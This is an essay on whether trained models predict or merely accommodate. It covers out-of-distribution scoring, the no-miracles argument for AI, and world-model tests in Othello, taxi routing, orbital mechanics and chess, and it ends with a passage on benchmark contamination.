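But many other drawings remained in the training data. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned collection, or about 12 million images, were still drawings, paintings or other renditions. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images with the renditions filtered out, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Training on sketches of other things had evidently helped CLIP recognize a sketch of a dog.

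Training sometimes selects for single examples as well as patterns. A network with enough spare capacity can store individual examples, and language models reproduce some passages word for word.

### One classifier, two hospitals

Pizzochero and Ratti illustrate their account with a network for detecting breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. The images came from two Dutch hospitals, Radboud University Medical Center and Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital, which prepare and stain tissue differently. Pathologists had marked the metastases, the places where the cancer had spread, on ten slides from each hospital. The slides yielded thousands of small square patches, half of them metastatic.

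The network was a ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier. It started with random weights, so it learned everything from its training data, up to 32,000 patches from Radboud. Training excluded two of Radboud's ten slides. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen metastatic patch higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Over five training runs, the network averaged 0.98 on the two excluded Radboud slides and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from Canisius.

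The unused Radboud patches are in-distribution, meaning that the same process produced them and the training data. They contain both the visual signs of metastasis and the marks of Radboud's staining, and training selected for both. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore classify correct answers on them as pure accommodations, even though the network had never processed those patches.

The Canisius patches are out-of-distribution. They contain the same signs of metastasis as the training patches, but with another hospital's staining, which training did not select for. Correct answers on them are therefore only partly predictions. A correct answer would be purely a prediction only if the input shared no patterns with the training data, but then it would be luck, because nothing in the training could connect the input to the right answer.

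### Measuring how new an input is

If answers can be mixed, it would be useful to know the proportions. Nobody can inspect the patterns directly, so Pizzochero and Ratti use the network's own representation as a stand-in. Just before its last layer, the ResNet18 turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Patches that the network processes in similar ways end up close together. With z(x) as the point for input x, scaled to length 1, and x₁ to xₖ as the k training inputs whose points are nearest to it, the prediction score is

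S = Dₖ(x) / √2, where Dₖ(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖z(x) − z(xⱼ)‖.

S is the average distance from the new input to its k nearest training inputs, divided by √2. None of the 512 numbers is negative, so two points can be at most a right angle apart as seen from the origin, which is a distance of √2. S therefore runs from 0, where the new input coincides with those training inputs, to 1, where it has nothing in common with any of them. With a single neighbour at angle θ, cos θ = 1 − S², so a score of 0.11 means an angle of about 9 degrees.

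Using a small k shows whether the training set contains an example nearly identical to the input, while using a large k shows whether the input falls in a region with many training examples. Pizzochero and Ratti consider large values of k more appropriate because they think training selects for patterns, but they report results for k from 1 to 1,000.

Most correct answers on Canisius patches had low scores. At k = 10 the median was 0.11, nine in ten were below 0.21 and the highest was 0.36. At k = 1,000 the median was still only 0.19. Wrong answers scored higher, with a median of 0.19 at k = 10. The network was almost completely confident in its correct answers up to a score of about 0.15, and beyond that its confidence fell steadily. The rank correlation between score and confidence was −0.85, where −1 would mean that confidence always falls as the score rises. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude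 that trained models are worst at producing the successes that predictivists value most.

Because this network is small and was trained at one hospital, they repeated the measurement on ESM-2, a Meta model with 650 million parameters that treats proteins much as a language model treats text. Biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, and ESM-2 learned by filling in hidden letters. Its training data date from 2021 or earlier. To test it, they hid 15% of the letters in 300 proteins drawn at random from entries added to the curated Swiss-Prot database in 2026.

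ESM-2's training set was too large to process, so a random sample of 10,000 older sequences took its place. This substitution can only make the scores too high, because the full set would contain closer neighbours. The median score for the 5,583 letters that ESM-2 filled in correctly was still only 0.16 at k = 1 and 0.22 at k = 1,000.

This second experiment is weaker than the first. A new database entry is often a close relative of old ones, as Pizzochero and Ratti acknowledge, so low scores are unsurprising. Each protein also gets a single score, so an easy gap and a hard gap in the same protein count as equally new. A score of 0.17 is hard to interpret without knowing what a really unfamiliar sequence, such as a random string of amino acids, would get. The maximum of 1 also may not apply here, because it depends on the representation containing no negative numbers.

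### Whether the argument proves too much

Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the same reasoning does not show that Einstein only accommodated the bending of starlight. Data available to him already reflected how gravity works, but his theory also had to satisfy principles. One was the equivalence principle, roughly the claim that nobody in a closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. The theory's implications for starlight depend partly on such principles, and that part remains a prediction. Training a network, by contrast, imposes only generic constraints unrelated to the subject, so nearly everything the network gets right about a new input comes from patterns in its data.

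That defense may work for Einstein, but it doesn't work for Mendeleev, who based his periodic law on the properties of known elements and had no deeper principle to derive it from. He estimated gallium's atomic weight from a regularity in existing data. If using such a regularity makes an answer mostly an accommodation, then his estimate, the standard example of a successful prediction, was mostly an accommodation too.

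Researchers have run a test similar to Mendeleev's on modern models. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) removed every material containing a given element from databases of materials. They trained models on the rest, then had them estimate the formation energy of each removed material (the energy change when it forms from its elements). They repeated this for one element after another. In 85% of these tests, a network that represents crystals as graphs of atoms reached an R² above 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68%.

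The models had no data on how the missing element bonds. But they had its position in the periodic table and its electronegativity, a measure of how strongly an atom attracts electrons, and these usually placed it among elements in the training data. The worst results were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, whose chemistry is too different from that of the others. The graph network's estimates for oxygen compounds were consistently too high, but they were mostly in the right order and had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values.

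A language model given descriptions of the crystals did well on ordinary held-back materials, but it was the worst of the five models on most of the missing elements that the researchers compared in detail. They suspect that it could not relate a missing element to similar ones because the element's symbol was just an unfamiliar token. How unfamiliar an element is can therefore differ greatly between models, depending on how each model represents it.

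The researchers describe most of these tests as interpolation, and so not very difficult. They are right to warn against calling such results extrapolation. But Mendeleev interpolated too, and his work was impressive because he had found the properties along which interpolation works. A person who has learned a law also answers new questions by applying a pattern from old cases. Under Pizzochero and Ratti's definitions, no success can be both reliable and purely a prediction. Their result is a good reason not to treat "unseen" as a synonym for "new", but it doesn't show that models lack general knowledge.

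### What a short distance can mean

A model that has learned a structure shared by old and new cases should represent them close together, so distance in the model's own representation probably can't distinguish accommodation from successful abstraction.

Suppose a network learns swing times from brass pendulums of many lengths, all on Earth. A tester then gives it a lead pendulum of a familiar length. The material of the weight doesn't affect the swing time, so a network that has learned this will place the lead pendulum exactly where it placed the brass one. S is 0 and the answer is right. The tester then moves the pendulum to the Moon. Location never varied in training, so the network may have learned to disregard that too. If so, S is again 0, but the answer is wrong because the pendulum takes nearly two and a half times as long to swing on the Moon. A pendulum copied from the training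 data would also have a score of 0. A score of 0 therefore doesn't distinguish between a stored example, a correct generalization, and a failure to register a difference that matters.

The hospital experiment has the same ambiguity. The median score for correct answers on unused Radboud patches was 0.10 at k = 1 and 0.18 at k = 1,000, compared with 0.10 and 0.19 on Canisius patches. Pizzochero and Ratti take the similarity as further evidence that the Canisius answers were accommodations. But by their own account, the Canisius patches contain patterns that the training data lacked, yet the scores are almost the same. The network may have learned that staining is irrelevant to cancer. Its training included random changes to the brightness and colour of the patches, a common technique for making a classifier less sensitive to such differences.

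*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that, under idealized conditions, a classifier trained on images of only one kind discards all information about what kind they are, because knowing that every picture is an X-ray, for example, doesn't help to tell one disease from another. Real networks don't compress their inputs so thoroughly, but the effect shows up in practice. The researchers trained a classifier on images of kidney tissue and tried to detect foreign images, such as photographs and handwritten digits, by their distance to the nearest training images. At a threshold that caught 95% of the foreign images, the method wrongly flagged 31.6% of the ordinary kidney images. It raised practically no false alarms when it used the representation of a general-purpose image network instead.

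*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. The researchers trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats. A detector based on distance in this representation space scored an AUC of 0.537 at picking out the dogs, hardly better than guessing. The prediction score would presumably count many of these dogs as familiar, although the network's training included no dogs and it had no correct label to give. Such a distance can therefore miss a new kind of input if the network represents it like a familiar one.

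The correlation of −0.85 is also weak evidence that new patterns as such cause the network to fail. The score and the network's confidence both come from the same 512 numbers, and much of the correlation may reflect the shape of the space those numbers define. Training had sorted the Radboud patches into two dense arcs, one for each diagnosis, with a sparse region between them. A patch that lands between the arcs is far from most training patches, so its score is high. It also tends to be close to the boundary between the diagnoses, so the network's confidence is low.

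Measuring distance in another representation only partly helps. The general-purpose network that separated kidney tissue from foreign images well was very poor at detecting kidney images of a type left out of training, with a false-alarm rate of 89.3%. Its representation captured the kind of image but not the difference between tissues. Every distance measure gives weight to some differences and not to others, so no single number can measure how new an item is.

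An experimenter can learn more by intervening. The studies of CLIP and of missing elements both removed something specific from the training data and measured the effect on the answers. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial language model, and they usually can't search its training text for passages similar to a test question. But they can change one detail of a question at a time and check whether the answer changes when it should.

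### The no-miracles argument for AI

If a model keeps answering new questions correctly, one might infer that something inside it corresponds to the world, because its success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Hilary Putnam made the best-known version of this argument in 1975, when he held that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least approximately true.

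Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel adapted the argument to AI in 2024. In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) defend a more cautious version about "quasi-representations", internal structures that would count as representations if they were also about something. For GraphCast, an AI system for weather forecasting, the question is then only whether it contains structures that match the weather well enough to explain its forecasts, not whether anything inside a network can really be about the weather. The conclusion is weaker than that of the 2024 argument, so sceptics of scientific realism can accept it too.

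The argument has two premises. Let A be some model used in science, and let F be how often such models succeed.

- P(A succeeds | A quasi-represents its target, F) is high.
- P(A succeeds | A does not quasi-represent its target, F) is low.
- Therefore, P(A quasi-represents its target | A succeeds, F) is high.

The argument includes F because the conclusion depends on how common good models are to begin with. Suppose the first probability is 90% and the second is 10%. If half of all models succeed, then half must quasi-represent their targets, and a successful model has a 90% chance of being one of those. If only 20% succeed, then only 12.5% quasi-represent their targets, and a successful model's chance of being one of those falls to about 56%.

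"Success" means making novel predictions, and Pizzochero and Ratti think this leads to a dilemma. If only pure predictions count as novel, trained models almost never make novel predictions. Even a model that matches its target perfectly would then rarely succeed, so the first premise is false. If any correct answer on an unseen input counts, most successes are accommodations, which are no miracle because training selected the model to produce them.

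The first half of the dilemma is sound but fairly harmless, since nobody needs such a strict definition. The second half is less convincing. Training explains how a network became accurate, but not what makes it accurate. Jarrett Leplin made the same point about theories with a tennis analogy. The qualifying rounds explain why only excellent players reach the Wimbledon final, but not what makes any particular finalist excellent. If a tissue classifier still works after the staining changes, the obvious explanation is that it has learned visual signs of metastasis that both hospitals' slides share.

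Pizzochero and Ratti accept much of this. They think evidence supports a model when it shows that the model has captured the real patterns in its subject, and that the way to get such evidence is to change the source of the inputs and see whether the answers stay correct. They also regard quasi-representations as close to what they call real patterns. The two sides therefore agree about which tests are worth running, but disagree about whether passing one should be called "novel prediction" and how surprising it would be for a model to pass without having captured any real patterns.

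Pizzochero and Ratti prefer to apply the word "novel" to the rule a model has found rather than to its individual answers. A rule is most novel if there was no scientific account of the connection it describes, less novel if it competes with an existing theory, and least novel if it only gives more accurate results than an existing theory. This is a sensible way to judge a model's contribution to science, but it is less useful for testing a language model's knowledge, because a model could understand the laws of motion very well without adding anything to physics.

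### Stating what is new about a test item

A test item can be new in one way and familiar in another, so a test designer should record how each item is new and how it is familiar. These descriptions should refer to the subject matter, such as the staining, element or law involved, and not only to distances inside the model.

| Test item | What is new | What it shares with the training data |
|---|---|---|
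| Unused tissue patch from the same hospital | The patch and its slide | Staining, preparation and the signs of metastasis |
| Tissue patch from a second hospital | Staining and preparation | The signs of metastasis |
| Compound of an element left out of training | The element and its bonds | Chemical trends among neighbouring elements |
| Protein added to a database in 2026 | The entry, and perhaps the sequence | Very often a family of related proteins |
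| Question about the invented mineral tessolite | The name | The ranking of materials by hardness |

A useful test item keeps the structure that the model is supposed to have learned and changes the other things the model might have relied on. The item has to share something with the training data, because otherwise no amount of understanding would lead to the answer. But if it shares everything, a correct answer could reflect knowledge of the data's quirks rather than knowledge of the subject.

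Saying that the model had never seen the questions is therefore not an adequate description of a test. In the pendulum example, a model could correctly answer a thousand unseen questions about weights made of lead, glass and oak while knowing nothing about gravity. A single question about a pendulum on the Moon would test that knowledge.

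## What a world model would predict that memorization would not

The question about a pendulum on the Moon is useful because a model that relies on remembered pendulums will answer it differently from a model that takes gravity into account. A question that both would answer the same way can't distinguish between them, even if it is new. Test designers therefore have to work out beforehand what answer each rival explanation of a model's success implies for each question.

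### Four ways to answer a new question

Suppose a model's training data include many examples of 1-metre and 4-metre pendulums, all on Earth, with swing times of about 2 and 4 seconds. A tester then asks for the swing time of a pendulum whose length does not appear in the data.

A model that works by verbatim recall has no stored answer for a new pendulum, so it can only guess or repeat the number for another one. A model might instead average over similar cases. Distributional association works similarly. If a name occurs among the same words as several familiar names, the model gives an answer similar to theirs. A model might also have learned a local rule of thumb, such as "add two seconds for every three extra metres", which fits both known lengths exactly. Finally, a model might have a structured world model, which would contain the square-root relation between length and swing time.

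| Explanation | Answer for 2.25 metres | Answer for 16 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | None, or a stored 2 or 4 seconds | None, or a stored 2 or 4 seconds |
| Averaging the two known cases | 3.0 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Rule of thumb | 2.8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Square-root law | 3.0 seconds | 8.0 seconds |

Averaging does as well as the law at 2.25 metres, and the rule of thumb is nearly right. Their answers are far apart at 16 metres, so one question like that distinguishes them better than a hundred about lengths between 1 and 4 metres.

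Rules of thumb are the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. A large enough collection of them can match a law's predictions within the range of the training data, so a critic can attribute almost any score to heuristics without saying which ones. But rules that a network learned separately may contradict one another or fail outside the cases they were learned from, and a tester can look for both kinds of failure.

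### Eka-silicon from its neighbours

Mendeleev's predictions for germanium, which he called "eka-silicon" because its place was below silicon, were good, but simple averaging does almost as well. Silicon, with an atomic weight of 28, is above the gap and tin, with 118, is below it. Arsenic, with 75, is on the right. Gallium belongs on the left, but nobody discovered it until 1875, so the nearest known element on that side was zinc, with 65. The average is

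(28 + 118 + 65 + 75) / 4 = 71.5.

The densities of the same four elements, in modern values, are about 2.3, 7.3, 7.1 and 5.7 grams per cubic centimetre, which average 5.6.

| Property of eka-silicon | Average of four neighbours | Average of silicon and tin | Mendeleev, 1871 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 71.5 | 73 | 72 | 72.6 |
| Density | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Oxygen atoms per atom in the highest oxide | 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

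Mendeleev's predictions for atomic weight (72) and density (5.5) were both slightly closer than the four-neighbour averages, but the margins are too small to mean much. He usually did average the neighbours, but nobody could tell from the two numbers whether he had done so here or used a law of nature. So even a correct prediction made fifteen years before the discovery can fail to distinguish theory from averaging.

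Eka-silicon's oxide is a better test. By the periodic law, elements in the same column combine with oxygen in the same proportion, so eka-silicon should form a dioxide, as silicon and tin do. Averaging all four neighbours gives 1.9 oxygen atoms per atom of eka-silicon, because zinc's oxide has one per zinc atom and arsenic's highest oxide has 2.5 per arsenic atom. Averaging only silicon and tin gives the right oxide but a density of 4.8, which is much too low. Averaging therefore works only if the right neighbours are chosen for each property, and choosing them already takes some knowledge of chemistry.

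Averaging also depends on having the right neighbours. In an alphabetical list, germanium comes between gallium and gold, whose atomic weights average about 133. Averaging works in the periodic table mainly because the table puts similar elements next to each other. A language model could find useful neighbours in a simpler way, because chemists tend to write about similar elements in the same passages. A test therefore needs a baseline that only has information about which elements appear together in text.

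### Othello and the trouble with legal moves

A world model is easier to distinguish from memorization in a small artificial world, where the tester knows every rule and can generate any case. The best-known example uses Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any line of enemy discs they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the best version made legal moves 99.99% of the time. Li's team then trained the network again on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in games from the full tree, which a look-up table of stored games could not have done.

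Li's team and others also trained probes to recover the discs' positions from the network's activations, and argued that the network used this internal representation of the board to choose its moves. In 2024 a researcher writing as jylin04 and several colleagues questioned whether the representation was one coherent board. They argued that the network computed it with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover particular situations.

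Legal moves can't settle that dispute. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random contains no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full.

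### Routes that meet at the same corner

Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that such a program would fail. They began with the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which concerns systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It implies that any two states that really differ will differ in what can follow them, although the difference may appear only after many steps. That suggests two requirements. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should accept at least one continuation after one sequence but reject it after the other.

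The compression metric tests whether a model accepts the same continuations after different sequences that lead to the same state. For example, if two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different routes, the same onward directions are legal for both. The tester samples 30 continuations from the model after one route and checks whether the model gives each turn in them a probability above a threshold, usually 1%, after the other route. A single failure gives that pair of routes a score of 0.

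The distinction metric uses pairs of routes that end in different states. For each pair, the true map implies a set of shortest continuations that are legal from one state and illegal from the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats as legal after only one of the routes. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that also distinguish the two states on the true map. The random Connect Four program has a recall of 0 because it never distinguishes positions.

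To test the metrics, the researchers built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and turned taxi trips into text. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained three networks on such sequences, without the map. The first trained on shortest routes, the second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths that simulated varying traffic, and the third on 91 million random walks.

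| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction: precision, recall | Valid trips without detours | With 10% random detours | With 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35, 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37, 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99, 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

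For the detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one. A driver with a map would then find another route. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes had found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. With a detour at one turn in a hundred, only 69% of its trips were valid, and with a detour at one turn in ten, almost none were.

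Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes that they had randomly corrupted at the network's own error rate. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were evidently not just random.

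The compression scores depend heavily on the 1% threshold, however. With a threshold of 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall. Those scores are imperfect, but they are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description, "very far from recovering the true street map". The two shortest-route networks still scored poorly at that threshold.

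The contrast was similar in Othello. A network trained on championship games scored 0 on compression and failed nearly all its games when one move in ten was a detour. One trained on random legal games scored 0.98 and was almost unaffected by detours. Championship games and shortest routes cover only a narrow part of their worlds, and a network can apparently do well on them without learning the rest.

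### Whether the taxi network had a map after all

A model's outputs can go wrong because it has no map or because it uses a good one incorrectly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activations when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. Then they tested whether the network used this information. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted the activity pattern for that intersection and added the pattern for another, one move from the destination. At 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new intersection in more than half of the attempts.

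The errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, so activity for one intersection partly activates others. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the network then outputs a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly late in a trip that is still far from its goal. Training trips typically began 9 moves from their destination, while the trips that produced the strange map began 32 moves away. Detours also leave the taxi far from its goal late in a trip, because they repeatedly send it the wrong way.

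Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network located the shared corner correctly after both routes in every pair, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. The continuations were long and unusual, and the network lost track of its position along them. So a low compression score doesn't show that the network lacks a map.

Something does go wrong on unfamiliar trips, and the researchers only partly fixed it. When they kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A world model in the strong sense has to give right answers in new cases, so this network is probably best described as having a partial one, which works well on short trips and less reliably on long ones. The two networks trained on shortest routes also look worse internally.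 Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other, so the original verdict on those networks seems right.

### The inductive bias probe

In the tests so far, a network does the same task it trained on. A person who understands how planets move can also use that understanding for something else, such as working out the force on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some patterns rather than others when there are too few data to distinguish between them. If training on one task has given a network a world model, the network should tend to learn patterns that fit that model when it learns a new task from a few examples.

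Their inductive bias probe (which is unrelated to the probes that read activations) starts from a proposed world model, written as a function φ that maps each input to a state. In Othello, φ turns a list of moves into a board.

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that any two lists of moves that lead to the same board have the same label.
2. Train a copy of the network further, or "fine-tune" it, on 100 labelled examples.
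3. Record the labels that this copy gives to a separate set of inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 small datasets in all.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the datasets.

There is no correct label for a board that the examples leave out, so the probe doesn't measure accuracy. It measures whether the predictions depend on the board. With m_D(x) as the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the two scores are

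R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if inputs in different states tend to get different ones. Both scores are needed because a network that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect. When the outputs are numbers, they instead compare the network's predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

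### Ten million solar systems

For the main experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate on new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999.

Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends on the masses and on the current relative positions and velocities. The network did badly on the inductive bias probe, which used these quantities as the state. After fine-tuning, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

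The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, with examples from about 10,000 simulated systems to find what law the predictions followed. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

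Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so these five strange formulas probably describe errors in the predictions, not laws stored inside the network. They still show that the predictions did not depend consistently on mass and distance. The oracle's predictions did, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from them for all five samples.

That oracle itself worked by averaging. For each case, it found the two examples with the most similar masses, positions and velocities, and based its prediction on them. Averaging can therefore reproduce a law of nature if the right variables define similarity, just as averaging neighbouring elements in Mendeleev's table can give the atomic weight of germanium. The network lacked the right measure of similarity, or at least didn't use it.

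### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. A network starts training with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after training, the tokens in the published network formed such a poor map of space that a circular orbit became a blurry cloud. Without accurate distances, a network has little chance of working out a force that depends on distance.

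Liu and colleagues trained networks on simpler simulated orbits, representing coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding some noise to stop errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. Fitting an ellipse takes more than two points, but two successive positions are enough to calculate a velocity, and the force determines how that velocity changes.

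The network with 100 positions seems to have learned something like Johannes Kepler's account of the planets, which describes their orbits as ellipses without explaining why. It predicted orbits more accurately than the force-based network. Kepler's ellipses are a general, structured description of orbits, not memorization. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the inductive bias probe tests only for the world model that the tester proposes, so a network that fails the test for Newton's laws could still pass one for Kepler's.

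A test in which a collision knocks a planet onto a new orbit could distinguish a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions from one that calculates the force from the last two. The first will make errors for a while, because most of those 100 positions belong to the old orbit, while the second should recover almost at once. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models will cope better with situations outside the training data, but their evidence comes from probes, not from a test of this kind.

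### A few examples may not bring out what a network has learned

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello and to a much simpler world in which an agent moves left or right along a line of two to five positions. On the line, the networks did well with few positions and worse with more. With five positions, the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, although its top choice of next move was always legal. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

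In Othello the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. Further tests suggested that it had learned enough about the board to determine the legal next moves, but not the full board. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board, the boards often had discs of the wrong colour, but the set of legal next moves was frequently right. The transformer was also more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same moves. This is roughly what one should expect, because training to predict the next move only rewards a network for learning the parts of the board that affect which moves are legal.

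One objection is that the probe may miss knowledge that a network has, and the same paper contains some evidence for this. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, which is no worse than the trained one on one measure and better on the other, so the probe showed no benefit from training on 20 million games. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The trained one also did better on two other questions about the board, so it had learned something useful about the board that the probe missed.

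Random labels may be part of the problem. A network with an excellent representation of the board might still give similar boards similar labels, which is usually sensible, and this would lower its D-IB. The result also clearly depends on the number of labelled examples used for fine-tuning, a choice that has nothing to do with Othello. The trained transformer scored 0.86 and 0.36 with 10 examples, and 0.58 and 0.85 with 500. Since one score fell as the other rose, more data didn't bring out a hidden world model. Across different kinds of network, better scores tended to go with better performance on the new questions, so the probe measures something relevant, though it is weaker evidence about any single network.

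### How many errors a world model may contain

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use a much stricter standard, calling a model sound if it never produces an illegal move after any legal sequence. They tested 24 small chess networks against programmed opponents that played legal moves chosen to provoke illegal replies. The most effective opponent always chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

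No network was sound. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when it played its preferred moves for both sides, in 67% of games against random moves, and in 97% against the hostile opponent. A tester who looked only at the games it played against itself would have greatly overestimated how well it had learned the rules.

Another opponent tried to make a board-reading probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network used the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, this opponent should have caused many illegal moves, but against the same network it was less effective at causing them than random play. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board recovered by the probe plays no causal role in choosing moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the opposite for intersections, so researchers have to check in each case whether a network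 uses what a probe finds.

Soundness is worth testing, but it is too strict as a definition of having a world model. A beginner at chess who makes an illegal move may still know how the pieces move. Where the errors occur is more informative. Errors that are rare and scattered, or that appear only in very long games, suggest that the language model has a good world model but can't access it reliably. If the errors begin where inputs stop resembling the training data, as with the model trained on shortest taxi routes, a collection of local rules is the better explanation.

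### Tests on large general models

All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and each learned a single task from scratch. The orbit network had no data on forces before fine-tuning, and none at any stage on tides, falling objects or projectiles. Its failure shows that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning Newton's laws, but it is weak evidence about a model trained on most of the world's physics textbooks.

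Vafa and colleagues also tested some language models in their 2024 paper, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, and its compression score was only 0.21.

The 2025 paper gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the other values. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. The masses within one solar system stay the same, so a solver who thought of the inverse-square law could calculate all the rest from one known value. Most of the predictions were poor. These models had certainly read Newton's law many times, so they most likely didn't recognize the problem as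 one about gravity. It is hard to distinguish a world model that a language model fails to apply from one it doesn't have, and a fairer test would include a prompt that identifies the numbers as forces.

The models in both experiments are now old, and newer tests let a model explore an unfamiliar world before answering. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared 517 people with five leading reasoning models in 43 small grid worlds. After exploring, both people and models had to fill in hidden frames, notice when a rule had changed, and plan a way to a goal. People did better than the models in every world and on every kind of task, and their scores were close to the best possible.

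A year later, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reported that language models with a good harness (the software that manages a model's actions and memory) could now do well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. The models worked out some of the games' mechanisms before triggering them, often by analogy with familiar things, as people did. Verbatim recall can't easily explain this. But many of the mechanisms show up as local, directly visible changes on the screen, so a player could make a lot of progress by learning one small rule at a time.

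## Checking that the answer was not in the training data

A question about a 16-metre pendulum can show whether a model uses the square-root law or a rule of thumb, but only if the model has to work out the answer. If a textbook in the training data gives 8 seconds for a 16-metre pendulum, the model can answer from memory. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in the training data.

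### How answers leak

The simplest kind of leak is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. The developers of the model Olmo 3 publish its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for one of the model's last training stages. The developers had reported Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic, and have since corrected the mistake.

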